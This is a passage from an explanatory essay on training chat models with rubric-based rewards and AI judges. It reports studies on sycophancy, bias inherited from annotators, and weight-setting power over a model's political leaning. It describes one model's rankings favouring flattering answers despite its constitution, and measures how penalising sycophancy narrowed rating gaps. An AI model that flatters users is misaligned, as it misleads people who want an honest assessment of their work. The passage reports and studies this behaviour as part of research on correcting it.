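In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found a way to inspect those decisions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and kept 89 for their experiments. Three small chat models scored candidate answers on each behaviour, then ranked the same answers with the constitution as a guide. The researchers worked out which weights on the behaviour scores best reproduced each model's rankings, and used the weighted sum as a reward.

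The weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the three models, Gemma 3, whose rankings had favoured flattering answers even though the constitution explicitly discourages them. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. With an ordinary reward model, a developer might not have noticed the problem, but here the researchers could correct it by changing the weight.

To test the correction, the researchers asked each trained model to rate the same poem or mathematical solution after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, which had not been in the training data. It did not disappear, partly because the scoring of sycophancy was imprecise.

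This is a promising remedy for users who want an honest opinion of their work, as the novelist might. But the researchers trained the models only on the best of a fixed set of answers, and stronger optimisation could encourage bad behaviour that none of the scored items covers.

The method also gives whoever sets the weights a lot of power. By changing the weights on political arguments, the researchers moved the models' answers from liberal to conservative, across about the same range that existing chat models cover. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge can be a good *extension* of the designers, but it has no *authority* to represent the public.

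### Do AI judges inherit annotators' biases?

Reward models can pass on bias if they learn from biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the chat models they trained, and those chat models also began to recommend more stereotypical films. The rubric-based reward passed on very little of the bias. It could penalise a model for treating men and women differently, but had no direct way to record that the stereotyped answer was preferred.

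Not every rubric offers this protection. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubrics and another applies them, and both learn to reproduce existing preference labels. *C2* (2026) trains its judge to recognise misleading rubrics, but uses preference labels to decide which rubrics are misleading. If most annotators had picked the longer, dangerous tacrolimus answer, either method would reward criteria that favoured it.

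Biases also remain in AI judges whose training data is unknown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 biases, with lower scores meaning less susceptible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, scored 11 for length, compared with 66 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The improvement was smaller for race (13 against 22) and gender (10 against 16). Both models are now out of date, and we can't tell from the scores whether annotators caused the biases.

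Telling an AI judge whose view to take is not a reliable fix. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave AI judges demographic profiles and compared their verdicts with those of real annotators from the same groups. The average effect was small because the profiles moved the judges closer to some groups and further from others, especially minorities. One source of this bias, according to the study, is instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. A judge told to answer "as a hospital pharmacist" may likewise not choose as pharmacists do.

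### Who benefits

The three methods reduce different parts of the gap between labellers and users:

| Method | Difference in prompts | Difference in judgement | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Remains for tasks that no program can check | Nearly disappears where the tests capture what the user wants | Shrinks, because the code has to run |
| Professionals' rubrics | Remains unless they start from users' requests | Shrinks on matters of fact | Shrinks if the writers know what tends to happen later |
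| AI judges with written principles | Can shrink, because labels are cheap enough to cover rare requests | Depends on the judge's knowledge and the principles | Mostly remains, because the judge doesn't see the outcome |

Programmers benefit most because they often want code that passes tests, and a model developer can run similar tests during training. But even programmers want things that are harder to test, such as code that a colleague can maintain.

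The pharmacist benefits if the developer finds the right expert. A physician who has seen tacrolimus levels climb after a course of Paxlovid can add a criterion about retesting the patient's blood, and an AI judge can then apply it to every answer on the subject. This brings some of the experience of day 9 into training, but the developer must first realise that the question needs a rubric.

People who want personal advice benefit least. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research on everyday tasks, has 4,014 criteria written with the help of experts, and about 40 per cent of them name a specific number, event or document. Its guidelines prioritise objective criteria and make criteria optional when they unavoidably depend on preference. That works for comparing mortgages. But when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner, most of what matters is particular to that person, and an AI judge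 has only the user's account of it. A principle against flattery may stop the chat model from just agreeing, but the consequences of its advice may take months to appear and are unlikely to be reported to the judge or the principle's author.
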